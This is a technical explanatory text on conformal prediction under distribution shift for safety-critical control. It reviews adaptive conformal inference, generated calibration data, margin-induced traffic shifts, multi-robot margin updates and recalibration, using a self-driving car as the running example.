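### Adjusting the level after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miscoverage level ε with a working level ε_t that changes at every step t. The program builds the usual interval with ε_t, waits for the outcome, and then sets

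ε_{t+1} = ε_t + η(ε − miss_t).

Here miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and η is the step size. A miss lowers the working level, which widens the next interval, and a hit does the opposite.

Gibbs and Candès used η = 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of ε = 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.00475 and each hit raises it by 0.00025, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

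The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If ε_t falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so the level rises again. If ε_t goes above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the level falls. It therefore stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the number of misses can differ from εT only by the total change in the level divided by η. This gives

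|share of misses − ε| ≤ (max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + η) / (ηT).

For ε₁ = ε = 0.05 and η = 0.005, the right-hand side is 191/T. After 1,000 steps, the share of misses could be 19 percentage points above the target. Reducing the possible deviation to 0.0001 takes 1.91 million steps. If each step is a ten-second run, that is 221 days of continuous driving.

A step size of 0.05 would cut this to 200,000 steps, but a single miss would then lower the level from 5% to almost zero, and a second miss would make the interval infinite. Gibbs and Candès call this a trade-off between adaptability and stability.

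The method was tested on daily stock-market volatility with ε = 0.1, and coverage was measured over windows of 500 trading days. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the coverage of fixed-level intervals fell during the 2008 financial crisis. The coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed within the range expected by chance if every day had a 10% probability of a miss.

### What a long-run average allows

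The guarantee covers the average miss rate over a long period, so it doesn't limit the miss rate on any particular day. Suppose the car makes 3,800 stops on dry roads, and the surrogate predicts all of them almost perfectly. The working level climbs from 5% to 100%, and the interval shrinks to almost nothing. Then winter comes, and the next 200 intervals all miss. The share of misses is 200 out of 4,000, exactly the 5% target, even though every interval at the start of winter was wrong. This case is extreme, but the guarantee permits it.

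The method also lowers its working level only after a miss. With a step size of 0.005, going from 5% to 1% takes 0.04/0.005 = 8 more misses than the target allows. That is tolerable if a miss means stopping half a metre from where the surrogate predicted, but not if a miss means a collision, because at least eight collisions would happen before the level reached 1%.

Rare failures make this worse. With ε = 0.0001 and the same step size, one miss pushes the level down to −0.0049, and each hit raises it by only 0.0000005. The interval then stays infinite for about 9,800 steps, so the method reaches its target mostly by giving uninformative intervals.

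The method also depends on measuring each outcome. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that it can handle arbitrary shifts "as long as feedback is provided". A controller that plans ten steps ahead needs bounds for all ten before any of their outcomes can be measured. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the errors of earlier forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

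Their controller steered a simulated robot and a simulated quadrotor past an obstacle with ε = 0.05. It had no collisions in 100 runs with each of three kinds of noise, while a controller that ignored the noise was safe in none of the robot's runs and in 40 to 45% of the quadrotor's. But these experiments hardly test adaptation. The noise described as time-varying is drawn at every step from one of two distributions, chosen at random, and if the odds of choosing each stay the same, the noise follows a single fixed distribution. The paper also describes the safety as high-probability, but its proposition bounds only an average over time steps.

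Later methods adapt faster. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adjusts to changes in the size of the shift and bounds the error over shorter periods. Bounding coverage at a given time also requires the probability of a miss to vary smoothly with the working level. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the program computes errors and intervals but keeps the same update rule, so its guarantee still applies only to the long-run average.

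### Generating data for the new surroundings

If the car can recognise what has changed, it may not have to wait for misses. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that a quantity the car can observe, such as traffic density or visibility, describes the state of its surroundings. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate prediction errors for any value of this quantity. During operation, the car measures the current value, generates several hundred matching errors, and uses them to calibrate its error bounds. It then plans a path that avoids every position the other vehicles could occupy within those bounds.

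Generated errors differ from real ones, so the method adds a correction to the half-width d. If real errors can be paired with generated ones so that no real error exceeds its counterpart by more than r, adding r to d restores the guarantee.

The researchers tested this in ORCA, a simulator of moving agents that avoid each other. A car shared a two-lane corridor with two other vehicles. In ten shifted environments, the other vehicles' speeds rose from a range of 0.5–1.0 to 0.55–1.05, and the sideways positions they headed for moved in steps of 0.03. The researchers trained the diffusion model on five of these environments and held out the other five. The car identified its environment from the average sideways speed of the other vehicles during a short initial period.

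The target was 90% coverage. With calibration data from the original environment, the car often collided if it planned its whole path at the start. Uncorrected generated data also led to some collisions. With the correction, coverage reached the target in all ten environments. Rahaman and colleagues show the safety rates only in a graph and describe them as "near-perfect". Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor, so the safety rate is a weak test of the bounds.

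The correction depends on an accurate value of r. One version estimates r from runs in the shifted environment, which an engineer may not have. The other calculates r from a formula that bounds the root-mean-square distance between generated and real errors, but the correction requires a bound on the largest distance. If 1% of errors grow by 10 metres and the rest stay the same, the root-mean-square distance is 1 metre, and adding 1 metre to d would not cover the errors that grew.

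Generating more errors doesn't allow a smaller ε either, because the model can't reliably reproduce rare errors that were missing from its training data. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the car's own behaviour to future work.

### When the margin changes the traffic

Those shifts are the main problem for the car that brakes earlier. Suppose the car predicts where drivers in the next lane will go, and 95% of its predictions are within 1.5 metres. The engineer adds a safety margin of 1.5 metres, so the car brakes earlier and more drivers pull in. If every metre of margin adds 0.4 metres to the 95th percentile of the errors, that percentile rises to 2.1 metres. A margin of 2.1 metres raises it to 2.34. If the engineer keeps increasing the margin to match, it approaches 2.5 metres, but each margin before that is too small to cover 95% of the errors that occur once it is in use.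 If every metre of margin added more than a metre to the percentile, the margins would grow without limit.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift and looks for a margin at which the distribution stops shifting, such as the 2.5 metres in this example. The difficulty is keeping the car safe until it reaches that margin.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) start with a margin large enough to be safe and reduce it in stages. They bound how far a change in the car's controls can move a pedestrian's path, and add this distance to the half-width. For example, if the new plan changes the braking by at most 0.5 metres per second squared, and each unit of change moves the pedestrian by at most 0.8 metres, the extra margin is 0.4 metres.

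This assumes that a small change in the system's behaviour causes only a small change in how people respond. But if a pedestrian steps out only when the car seems to be stopping, a tiny change in braking can shift their position by several metres.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams of robots that react to one another. Errors within a team are dependent, so each mission counts as one calibration run, regardless of team size. If one of five robots is allowed to exceed its bound, the mission's score is the second-largest of the five robots' errors.

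The robots carry out n missions with the current margin r_old, and the rule for calibration-conditional coverage gives a bound q on the mission score. The new margin r must then satisfy

r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|,

where κ limits how much any mission's score can change per unit of change in the margin. To see why this works, imagine repeating a mission with the same random events but the new margin. If its score was at most q before, it is at most q + κ|r − r_old| now, which the new margin covers. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − ε after the update, with probability at least 1 − δ.

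In the traffic example, suppose κ is 0.4 and the engineer starts with a margin of 4 metres. The 95th percentile is then 3.1 metres, ignoring sampling error. The smallest margin the rule allows is (3.1 + 0.4 × 4)/1.4 = 3.36 metres, and with that margin the 95th percentile falls to 2.84 metres. The next update gives a margin of 2.99 metres. The margins again approach 2.5 metres, but from above, so each is large enough.

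When there are several kinds of robot, each has its own margin and κ, and the rule counts changes in all the margins together. If no set of margins satisfies the rule, the robots return to the initial margins, which Cherenson and Panagou assume are safe.

They tested the method in three simulated tasks with a coverage target of 90%.

| Task | Missions | κ for the two kinds of robot | Coverage with the correction |
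|---|---|---|---|
| Six drones sharing a load | 5 updates of 500 | 0.106 and 0.324 | 99.93% and 96.11% |
| Ground robots and drones in formation | 10 updates of 300 | 9.4 and 10.3 | above 90% for both |
| Ground robots and drones tracking a target | 10 updates of 300 | 1.6 and 11.6 | above 90% for both |

With κ set to zero, coverage in the formation task fell below the target and more robots hit obstacles. In the tracking task, coverage did not stay consistently above the target. The correction therefore matters, but it also slows progress, since with κ near 10 an update can close at most about a tenth of the distance between the current margin and q.

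The result depends on κ. Cherenson and Panagou derived it from the equations of motion and the control algorithm for the load-sharing task, and they state the values they used for the other two tasks. Nobody has comparable equations for human drivers.

### Plans that leave the calibration data

A controller can also cause a shift without affecting anyone else, by taking the system into states that the calibration runs rarely visited. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) handles this by giving more weight to calibration data close to the planned state and control input. A calibration point at distance s gets weight bˢ, where b is between 0 and 1. The controller uses the weighted errors to bound its model's error and keeps further from obstacles where the bound is large.

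To limit the resulting coverage gap, they assume that the total variation distance between the error distributions at two points is at most c times the distance between the points. Suppose c is 0.05 and b is 0.1, with 100 calibration points at distance 0.1 from the plan and 900 at distance 2. With equal weights, the gap could be 18 percentage points. The distance-based weights reduce it to 2.9 points, but they add up to only about 88, so the bound is finite only if ε is at least 1.1%. If the plan moves far from all the data, every weight shrinks and the bound becomes infinite.

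The assumption fits a system with random noise, but the true system in the paper is deterministic. The model's error at each point is therefore a single number, and the total variation distance between two different numbers is 1, however close they are. A limit on how fast the error itself changes would suit this system better.

In one experiment, a simulated car had to cross a region with unfamiliar steering and acceleration. It failed in two of ten runs with an ordinary controller, in one of ten with an error bound of the same size in every direction, and in none of ten with the full method. A simulated quadcopter succeeded in eight of ten runs with the full method and four of ten with the ordinary controller. The car's ten runs without a failure show only that its failure probability p is at most 26%, with 95% confidence.

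The guarantee also weakens every time the controller replans, because the miscoverage levels add up. The experiments used a miscoverage level of 0.1/15 per step, so the bound on total miscoverage reaches 100% after 150 plans, even without a coverage gap.

### Freezing the system and calibrating again

The simplest remedy is to freeze the system, including its safety margin, before calibrating it, and to recalibrate after every change. If the engineer calibrates the car and then uses the result to set a new margin, the calibration no longer applies to the changed car. The engineer should instead choose the margin first and then certify the finished car with fresh runs. This approach doesn't require assuming any limit on how other drivers react.

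Recalibration is feasible in a simulator, since the 29,956 failure-free runs needed to certify p ≤ 0.0001 take only about five hours on 100 computers. But the simulated drivers have to react to the new software as real drivers would. Recorded traffic doesn't react, so replaying it would miss the change that made recalibration necessary.

Frequent updates require more testing, because each certification has its own chance of error. If every version were slightly too dangerous, 52 weekly updates with δ = 0.05 for each would produce two or three wrong certificates a year on average. Dividing δ among the updates, as with the region labels, raises the requirement to about 69,500 runs per update.

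The same test is impractical on real roads. With one braking event every 1,000 miles, it takes about 30 million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would need 30 weeks, and with weekly updates, each version would be replaced before the test finished.

To reuse the old certificate after a small update, an engineer can bound the new failure probability by the old one plus the probability that the two versions behave differently on a run. In a simulator, the engineer can run both versions under the same conditions and compare them. But by the rule of three, showing that the probability of a difference is below 0.0001 again takes about 30,000 runs. The engineer needs fewer runs only if they can prove from the code that the update has no effect under most conditions.

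Even if the car stays the same, its surroundings can change, so the engineer still has to monitor them, for example by counting misses. At a miscoverage level of 5%, 1,000 runs should produce about 50 misses, and 80 would be strong evidence that the calibration is out of date. At a level of 0.0001, 1,000 runs would usually produce none, even if the miss rate had risen fivefold.
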